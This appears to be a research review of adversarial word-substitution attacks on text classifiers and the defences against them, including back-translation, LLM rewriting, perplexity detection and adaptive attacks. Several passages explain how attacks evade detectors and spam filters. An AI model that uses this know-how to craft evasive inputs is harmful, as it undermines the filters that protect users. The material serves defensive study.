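Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back again. It can remove a substitution in much the same way as a synonym code, because two English words with the same Chinese translation may both come back as the same English word. A translation program also tends to produce common words and ordinary phrases, so it may replace an odd substitute with a more usual word.

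Many substitutes are odd enough for this kind of rewriting to help. Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, compared 20,981 attacked film reviews with their originals, using five attacks, three classifiers and two collections. The attacked texts had a higher average perplexity in all 30 combinations. When PWWS attacked BERT on IMDb, for example, the average rose from 93 to 185. Their defence selects the words that most influence the classifier, up to a tenth of the total, and searches their WordNet synonyms for replacements that lower the perplexity.

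*TextShelter* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes two repairs to the text before back-translating it, and leaves the classifier unchanged. The first checks each character against a list of standard ones and replaces any that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes, such as the Cyrillic "а". The second is a spelling corrector based on the semi-character network of Pruthi and colleagues, with ELMo vectors added for context. It trains on misspellings that may also affect a word's first and last letters. The program then translates the text into Chinese and back once. The repairs come first because misspellings can confuse the translator, though synonyms usually do little harm.

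Chang and colleagues tested word substitutions separately, using PWWS on three older neural classifiers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three classifiers. The spelling corrector is the original by Pruthi and colleagues, used alone.

| Data | After-attack accuracy | Spelling corrector | DISP | Adversarial training | TextShelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 17.2% | 32.1% | 36.3% | 48.6% | 67.4% |
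| SST-2 | 47.3% | 51.3% | 54.9% | 56.4% | 66.5% |
| AG's News | 16.7% | 52.9% | 26.7% | 49.4% | 57.2% |

TextShelter did best on all three collections. The spelling corrector's results varied far more, with a gain of only four points on SST-2 but 36 on news, where it came close to TextShelter. This corrector tends to keep valid words it knows, so the most likely explanation for the gain on news is that PWWS often chose words outside the corrector's vocabulary, which the corrector then replaced with less misleading ones. If so, its success on news depended on the substitutes being rare, as the success of FGWS does.

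In these tests, DISP raised a convolutional network's accuracy on news from 17.0% to 25.7%, but Wang, Xiong and He reported a rise from 37.1% to 76.5% for the same kind of classifier, data and attack. Chang and colleagues suggest that their attacked texts contained too many changes for DISP to find reliable context. They may also have set DISP up less well, which would exaggerate TextShelter's lead. A defence that retrains the classifier on blends of each word's synonyms did better than DISP. On news, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 53.8 points, compared with 43.8 for TextShelter, and it nearly matched TextShelter when the classifier was BERT.

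Chang and colleagues also measured what each part contributes, using an LSTM classifier, short film reviews from SST-2, and attacks that mixed letter edits with word substitutions.

| Parts in use | Accuracy on unattacked texts | Accuracy on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.2% | 39.7% |
| look-alike repair | 83.2% | 40.1% |
| spelling correction | 80.5% | 49.9% |
| back-translation | 84.0% | 59.4% |
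| spelling correction and back-translation | 81.7% | 73.4% |
| all three | 81.7% | 75.2% |

Spelling correction alone gained about 10 points and back-translation about 20. Together they gained nearly 34, more than the sum of the two, probably because the translator works better on text without misspellings. Spelling correction was the only part that lowered accuracy on unattacked texts. This test can't show how much spelling correction helps against word substitutions alone, because every attacked text could also contain misspellings.

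The choice of language made a modest difference. On news, translating through Chinese lowered accuracy on unattacked texts from 90.4% to 87.6%, while Italian lowered it only to 89.5%. Italian also restored slightly more accuracy after an attack (58.9% compared with 57.2%), and Japanese did worse than both. A language closer to English evidently preserves more of the text without leaving more of the adversarial substitutions in place.

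To check for lost meaning, Chang and colleagues compared texts before and after back-translation using BERTScore, which measures how similar the words of two texts are in context. The scores were between 91% and 93%. This is only weak evidence that film reviews keep their meaning, because changing "good" to "bad" in a long text would barely lower the score. They report a total running time of up to two seconds for most texts and up to five for very long ones, which is acceptable for a review site but slow for a filter handling thousands of messages a second.

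### Rewriting with language models

Some of the first systems to rewrite text with a language model used BERT. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a method that makes several copies of a text, hides random words in each, and uses BERT to fill the gaps. The paper calls this purification, a term from image recognition, where a program adds random noise to a picture and then removes it along with the attacker's changes. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) develops the idea further and reports success against both letter edits and word substitutions. Because the words to hide are chosen at random, a substitute can remain in some copies, where it can also mislead BERT about the words around it.

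A program can also learn to rewrite text from examples. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents ATINTER, a T5 language model trained on pairs of attacked and original texts. The pairs include unfinished attacks, on the reasoning that every step of an attack makes the true label less likely and should be reversed. The classifier stays unchanged. ATINTER is closer to spelling correction than the other rewriters because it is trained to reproduce the original text, but like DISP, it needs examples of attacks.

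Large language models can rewrite a text from written instructions, without special training. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts that TextFooler had attacked. They tested the attack at two strengths, allowing it to consider either 12 or 50 possible replacements for each word. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Data | Replacements considered | After-attack accuracy | Random hiding and refilling | GPT-3.5 |
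|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| IMDb | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| AG's News | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% | 83.6% |
| AG's News | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% | 81.3% |

GPT-3.5 seems to do far better than refilling against the stronger attack, but its instructions include the correct label. Its task is to rewrite the sentence, keeping the meaning, so that the classifier assigns that label. Nobody could use this defence on real texts, because a defender who knew the correct label would not need a classifier.

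Moraffah and colleagues also tried two other sets of instructions on the strongly attacked news texts. One left out the instruction to correct the label, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78%. They take this as evidence that the method works even when the correct label is unknown. However, their description doesn't make clear whether these instructions still included the wrong label. If so, they revealed to GPT-3.5 that the text had been attacked and which of the four topics to avoid. In a task with only two labels, this would reveal the correct one.

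Only the third version, which simply asks for a paraphrase, clearly withholds all the labels. It reached 52.7%, well above the 19.4% without a defence and the 34.9% for refilling, although Moraffah and colleagues took both of those lower figures from Li, Song and Qiu, so the attacked texts may not have been the same. By this rough comparison, plain paraphrasing gave a little over half the gain that GPT-3.5 achieved with the correct label. The 95.1% that Moraffah and colleagues report for unattacked news texts appears to be the classifier's own accuracy without any rewriting, so it is unknown how much paraphrasing would reduce accuracy on ordinary users' texts.

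Their examples also show that GPT-3.5 needed to restore little of the original text for the classifier to label it correctly. In the news story about the "fraud squad chief", the rewritten version kept the attacker's phrase "hoax battalion leiter", but the classifier still returned to the right topic with 98.4% confidence. In another story, consumer prices fell because a rise in energy costs had reversed. In the rewritten version, they fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", which is the opposite cause, but the classifier labelled it as business news with 99.9% confidence. A rewrite can therefore be fluent and correctly classified but false, which would matter if anyone used the text for more than its label.

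Other systems give the rewriter less information about the answer. In *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024), one language model cleans each text before another classifies it. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) uses instructions that contain no labels. Under one set, the model paraphrases each sentence in a neutral tone and removes any distinctive style. Under a second set, it writes summaries. Neutral paraphrasing could work well for news topics, but film reviews often convey opinion through tone. A neutral version of "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" might no longer be recognisable as praise.

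Chang and colleagues describe another system from 2025, LLMAD, which first detects changes and then corrects them with a specially trained language model. They report an average improvement of 66.8% over no defence, at a fairly high cost. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested an attack that rewords a paper's abstract to get a higher score from a language model reviewing the paper. Paraphrasing the abstract again as a defence reduced the effect but did not remove it.

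### Restoring the word or deciding the label

A rewriter can correct a label by restoring the original word, by removing or replacing the misleading word, or by predicting the right label and writing a text to match. Given "Old-form moviemaking at its way", it can change "way" to "best", which restores the original word, or drop "at its way", which removes the misleading one. If it predicts that the review is positive, it can instead add praise, whether or not the rest of the sentence supports it.

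Back-translation is unlikely to decide the label, because the translator has no information about the labels. One of TextShelter's examples suggests that back-translation can restore some of the evidence lost through substitution. VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a list of words, gave the original review +0.96, the version with substituted words −0.27, and the repaired version +0.65. The repair evidently produced positive words again, though a single example can't show whether they were the original ones.

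CHECKHARD is the clearest example of a defence that decides the label itself. It replaces one word at a time and records how often the label changes. If replacing any one word changes the label often enough, the program takes a vote among the new labels. Labels that match the original don't count, so with only two possible labels the vote always reverses the original. The program can also consult a second classifier. In a test with PWWS attacks on a convolutional network, CHECKHARD scored about 70% at both detecting attacks and correcting labels when it took its replacements from a different attack and used no second classifier. Adding RoBERTa raised both scores to as much as 93.3%. It also made the convolutional network more accurate on unattacked reviews, where there was nothing to restore. Much of the improvement must therefore come from RoBERTa being the better classifier.

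The same may be true of a large language model that rewrites texts, even if its instructions contain no labels. This could be checked by asking the model to classify the attacked text directly. If it did as well as the whole pipeline, the smaller classifier would add nothing. Moraffah and colleagues do not report this comparison for GPT-3.5, and current models are much more capable. For film reviews and news topics, a defender who can afford to run one on every text might use it as the classifier. Rewriting makes more sense when the smaller classifier has learned something that the language model hasn't, such as a company's own rules for sorting complaints. The language model then can't supply the label, and the defence depends on how well a plain paraphrase removes the attack.

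## Adversarial texts that are grammatical and natural

Any careful reader would notice something wrong in many of the attacked texts in these experiments, such as "Hoax battalion leiter". Others, such as "A racer wants to head for the finish line", read naturally. How well the defences cope with this second kind of substitution depends on how attackers make a word fit and on how many attacks still succeed when they do.

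### How attacks restrict their output

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe an attack as a search with two conditions. The edited text x′ must fool the classifier F, and it must pass a set of tests C₁ to Cₙ that compare it with the original x:

F(x′) ≠ y, and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every i

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" sorts the tests for adversarial text into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails a test of meaning. "Shall I compares thee" fails a test of grammar, and "5umm3r's" may exceed a limit on changed letters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but fails the test of suspicion, because a reader may suspect tampering.

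A program can't directly measure whether an edit preserves meaning or makes a reader suspicious, so attacks rely on simpler checks. A part-of-speech check requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, which would rule out "at its aggrandize", where a verb replaces a noun. A word-similarity check requires the vectors of the two words to point in nearly the same direction, and a sentence-similarity check compares one vector for each whole text in the same way. A grammar check runs a free proofreading program such as LanguageTool, which uses thousands of handwritten rules, and rejects edits that add errors.

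The strictness of these checks matters as much as the choice of checks. TextFooler accepts a substitute if the cosine similarity between the two word vectors is at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. After asking people which edits kept the meaning, Morris and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, or about 26 degrees. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentence vectors and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. These changes produced TF-adj, the strict version of TextFooler used in several of the detection tests.

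Loose checks can make an attack look better than it is. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both on short film reviews, the genetic attack's search succeeded more often, at 95.0% compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, therefore restricts the attacks before it compares the defences. Loose checks can also make a detector look better than it is, since a high detection rate against TextFooler partly reflects the poor substitutes that TextFooler accepts.

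### Substitutes from a masked language model

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all take their substitutes from a masked language model. For a given position, each attack tries the model's predicted words on the classifier until the label changes. It therefore chooses its candidates by much the same test that a detector with a similar model would apply.

Suppose an attack hides one word and picks a substitute from a model's 50 most probable replacements, while a detector hides each word in turn and flags any that falls outside the same model's top 50. The detector can never flag the substitute, because the attack and the detector use the same surrounding words. It will flag some of the writer's own words, since people often choose words that a model doesn't expect. The detector can sometimes flag a substitute if it uses a different model, or if the attack changes several words and so alters the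 context of each. Still, the similarity between attack and detector probably explains much of why perplexity caught so many fewer of BAE's attacks on news texts than of TextFooler's.

These attacks keep the text fluent but are less faithful to its meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the replacements that different methods produce for the word "On". Counter-fitted word embeddings produce "Regarding" and "Concerning", but also "Orn" and the French "Sur". BERT produces "following", "completed" and "ongoing", which may fit the sentence but aren't synonyms of "on". Embeddings therefore tend to produce odd words that a detector can find, while a masked language model may produce an ordinary word that changes the sentence's meaning, such as "bad" for "good".

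### How natural the published attacks are

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Wrong verb forms, as in "i can't compares", rose from 25 to 328. An ordinary grammar checker would have been useful for detecting these two attacks.

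In the same study, people rated how strongly they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits changed a description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that labels the second version negative is arguably correct. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that most of them fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

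The largest study of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 adults a mixture of original reviews and successful attacks, none longer than 50 words. The attacked texts came from nine attacks run with their default settings. Readers gave the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the attacked texts, and they judged 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the attacked texts to be computer-altered. The table gives the results for six of the attacks. For the last column, readers compared each attacked text with its original.

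| Attack | Source of substitutes | Readers gave the original label | Judged computer-altered | Readers saw added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | word embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| genetic (faster version) | word embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
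| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% |

BAE and CLARE added the fewest grammar errors of the six, but readers gave their texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Many of these texts are therefore not adversarial, because the substitutions changed the review's meaning and the classifier was right to change its label. This complicates the detection results for BAE, because a defence that restores the original label of such a text may be assigning a label that the text no longer supports.

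The two studies found nearly the same accuracy in detecting TextFooler's texts. Judges in the study by Morris and colleagues told them from real ones with 69.2% accuracy. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and accepted 78.6% of the originals, which works out at 70% accuracy on an equal mix of the two.

Readers outside an experiment would probably notice less, because these participants knew that a program had replaced words in some of the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also gave equal weight to lightly edited texts and heavily edited ones, with up to 40% of the words changed, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. Even when participants suspected a text, they identified only 45% of the altered words.

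Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with some surprise, that grammar errors did not make readers suspicious, but this conclusion looks doubtful. It is based on readers reporting errors more often in texts that they took to be human-written. However, the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, the finding reverses, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical but only 44.6% of those they thought grammatical. Reversing this measure would also remove a contradiction in the published results, where CLARE's texts contain errors most often of all nine attacks even though CLARE adds errors least often.

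### How many natural attacks succeed

Stricter checks made attacks harder to notice but also made most of them fail. With TF-adj, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4 on all three collections of reviews, and the judges' accuracy in spotting altered texts fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%). The table shows how often each attack made BERT misclassify a text. The last three columns give the success rates when Morris and colleagues removed the three checks one at a time.

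| Data | TextFooler | TF-adj | Without word similarity | Without sentence similarity | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

Requiring a close match in meaning stops most attacks. Dropping the grammar check raises the success rate by at most about one percentage point, so an attacker who already uses very close synonyms can add the check and lose almost no successful attacks.

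Requiring grammatical text would block more attacks when the attacker uses looser synonyms, but many would still succeed. LanguageTool found added errors in 52.8% of TextFooler's IMDb texts. An attacker who discarded those texts would still succeed on about 40% of the reviews. On the short film reviews, where 28.3% of the adversarial texts had added errors, the attacker would succeed on about 62%. Searching for other substitutes could only raise these rates. Some of the remaining texts would contain edits like TextFooler's "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but would probably seem odd to a reader.

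These results suggest that detectors may owe much of their success to attacks that leave odd words behind, so their scores may overstate how well they would handle a careful attacker. But a careful attacker also has fewer attacks that work. The table combines the two effects for perplexity, as an earlier table did for FGWS, using the IMDb figures of Yoo and colleagues.

| Attack | Successes per 100 reviews | Missed by perplexity | Undetected successes per 100 |
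|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99 | 51.3% | 51 |
| BAE | 64 | 73.0% | 47 |
| TF-adj | 11 | 75.5% | 8 |

Checking perplexity catches only half as large a share of TF-adj's attacks as of TextFooler's, yet about a sixth as many TF-adj attacks get through. BAE is harder to defend against, since nearly as many of its attacks get through as TextFooler's, although some of the 47 BAE attacks that do would be reviews whose meaning has changed.

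Strict attacks rarely succeed, apparently because there are too few very close synonyms to try. Searching more thoroughly helped little on short film reviews, where a genetic search that queried the classifier about 160 times as often raised TF-adj's success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. An attacker who rewrites whole sentences has many more alternatives, and Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar.

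A low success rate per text may also be too high for a spam filter. With TF-adj, someone who needs a particular review to pass has about one chance in ten, but a spammer who sends 20 different messages, each with an independent 10.6% chance, has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

When a strict attack succeeds, it can leave almost nothing to correct. TF-adj changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which changed BERT's label for the sentence. The two words are one edit apart, so even a traditional corrector would have "film" among its candidates. But both versions are good English, and a corrector that replaced "films" only if "film" fit hundreds of times better would not change it.

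### The limit on any detection score

A detector that relies on a single score can do no better than the difference between that score's values on clean and attacked texts. Let P be the distribution of the score on clean texts and Q its distribution on attacked ones. If the detector flags every text whose score falls in a set A, its false positive rate is P(A) and its true positive rate, the share of attacked texts it catches, is Q(A). Therefore

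true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ max over all sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between P and Q. When the score has a fixed number of bands, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bands' probabilities under P and Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Changing the threshold can't beat this limit, because each threshold is a choice of A.

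The table gives invented percentages for a detector that sorts texts into four bands of fluency.

| Fluency | Clean texts | Clumsy attack | Natural attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| very odd | 5% | 40% | 6% |
| odd | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| ordinary | 50% | 22% | 49% |
| very fluent | 30% | 8% | 27% |

For the clumsy attack, the differences are 35, 15, 28 and 22 points, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 50 points. Flagging the top two bands catches 70% of attacks and flags 20% of clean texts, a difference of the full 50 points. For the natural attack, the distance is only 4 points, so with a false positive rate of 10%, no use of this score can catch more than 14% of attacks. Random flagging would catch 10%.

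The limit applies to each score separately. A score from a stronger language model, or one that queries the classifier, may separate texts that GPT-2's score cannot. Suppose that replacing a few words at random sharply lowers the classifier's confidence for 8% of the clean texts and 70% of the natural attacks in the same example. The gap is then 62 percentage points, although the two groups read equally well. This can happen because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the boundary between two labels, however fluent it is.

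Detectors use the classifier in several ways. Zhang and colleagues compare their own method with WDR, which trains a second program on how the classifier's scores react to each word, and GradMask, which hides the words that most influence the classifier and measures the change in its confidence. The detector built by Yoo and colleagues uses the vector z that the classifier computes just before choosing a label. It compresses the vector to 100 numbers and calculates

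D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average vector of the training texts with the predicted label, and Σ describes how those vectors usually vary. Yoo and colleagues leave outliers out of both estimates. A large D means that the text lies far from ordinary texts with that label, so the detector flags it.

Their results against TF-adj on IMDb, with BERT as the classifier, show how the two kinds of score differ on real data. All three detectors flagged 10% of the clean texts.

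| Detector | Uses the classifier? | Attacks caught | Gap over false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity | no | 24.5% | 14.5 points |
| FGWS | yes | 72.6% | 62.6 points |
| distance from ordinary texts | yes | 98.8% | 88.8 points |

These gaps are lower bounds on the total variation distance, because another threshold might give a larger gap. For perplexity, the distance is at most about 36 points if texts become steadily more likely to be attacks as perplexity rises. Under that assumption, a maximum gap of d requires an AUC of at least (1 + d)/2, and the AUC was 67.9%.

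Detectors that use the classifier don't always separate adversarial texts from ordinary ones well. On the short SST-2 reviews, the detector of Yoo and colleagues caught only 48.0% of BAE's attacks on BERT at the same false positive rate. Short texts are harder for every detector, but changes in meaning may also contribute. If BAE has turned a favourable sentence into a truly unfavourable one, the classifier should represent it like any other unfavourable sentence, and a detector would have no basis for flagging it.

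### Attacks built against the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can try to remove the evidence it uses. Wang, Xiong and He tested this with adaptive versions of five attacks, which query the detector and the classifier together. They used news texts and a convolutional network, and compared FGWS with their own vote over random synonyms. The table gives the accuracy after each defence for three of the attacks, first on texts made to fool the classifier alone and then on texts from the adaptive version. The hard-label attack uses only the label the classifier chooses, not its confidence scores.

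| Attack | No defence | FGWS, saved texts | FGWS, adaptive | Vote, saved texts | Vote, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| hard-label | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit when the attacker could query it. Against PWWS, the accuracy it recovered fell from about 39 points on saved texts to only 8. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks avoided rare words. If so, the results show how FGWS performs against substitutes that are not rare, a question Mozes and colleagues had left open.

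The vote lost little accuracy in the adaptive test, but its results call for caution. Its accuracy against the hard-label attack was slightly higher in that test than on saved texts. A complete search would have found attacks at least as effective as the saved texts, so this search probably missed some. Wang, Xiong and He attribute the vote's strength to its randomness, which makes it difficult for the attacker to tell whether an edit has helped. An attacker could reduce this uncertainty by submitting each version several times and averaging the answers. A spammer might not even need to do this, because the same borderline message gets a new random draw each time it is sent.

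Adaptive attacks can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. With RoBERTa on IMDb, the stronger PWWS attack by Yoo and colleagues lowered their own detector's AUC from 97.2% to 92.0% and raised that of FGWS from 93.6% to 95.3%. Adjusting the classifier with 80 previously detected attacks raised their detector's AUC to 94.5%. A more extreme attack, meant to approximate an attacker with full access to the classifier, evaded their detector, but its texts had more grammar errors, higher perplexity and less resemblance to the originals. A defender might therefore combine a fluency score with one based on the classifier, though these tests did not include an attack on such a combination.

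The main results for several defences come only from attacks on the undefended classifier. These defences include the Python autocorrector, GPT-3.5's rewriting, the ELECTRA-based detector and the detector that refills gaps with a masked language model. The same is probably true of DISP, which Wang, Xiong and He left out of their adaptive test because it needed too much computation.

Two other defences were tested against attackers who could query the protected classifier, but the attacks were restricted in ways that favoured the defence. The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues was tested only against letter edits, and the synonym encoder apparently only against synonyms from its own embeddings. Neither test included fluent substitutes from a masked language model.

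### Current language models as classifiers

Almost all the classifiers in these experiments are BERT, its relatives or older networks. Large language models can now classify text too, and some recent evidence suggests that attacks still work on them. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* describes them as susceptible to adversarial examples in text classification. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used language models to generate adversarial texts against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four classification tasks, and reports that models the attack had not queried also misclassified the texts.

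Both of those models date from 2024, and an attack that generates text with a language model gives little evidence about synonym swaps. A search found no measurement from 2026 of how often natural word substitutions mislead a current model. The nearest evidence is the 2026 attack on language models that review papers, in which rewording an abstract raised the score. That attack changed whole passages, and a small shift in the score counted as success, so it doesn't show how often replacing single words makes a model choose the wrong label from a fixed set.

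A current model would probably resist most simple substitutions. Its training data includes "runner" and "racer" in far more contexts than BERT's did, and strict synonym attacks fooled even BERT on only 5% to 15% of texts. But attackers can use the same models to write their substitutes. Such a model could check meaning, grammar and tone together, so it might find natural edits that TF-adj missed using two similarity thresholds and a rule-based proofreader.

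A useful test would start with substitutions that human readers had judged natural and faithful to the original label. It would also need a control, because a language model may change its answer on a borderline review after any rewording, or even when given the same prompt twice. Only label changes beyond that background rate would count as successes for the attack. The test would still include small classifiers, since a filter that processes many texts may not be able to run anything larger.
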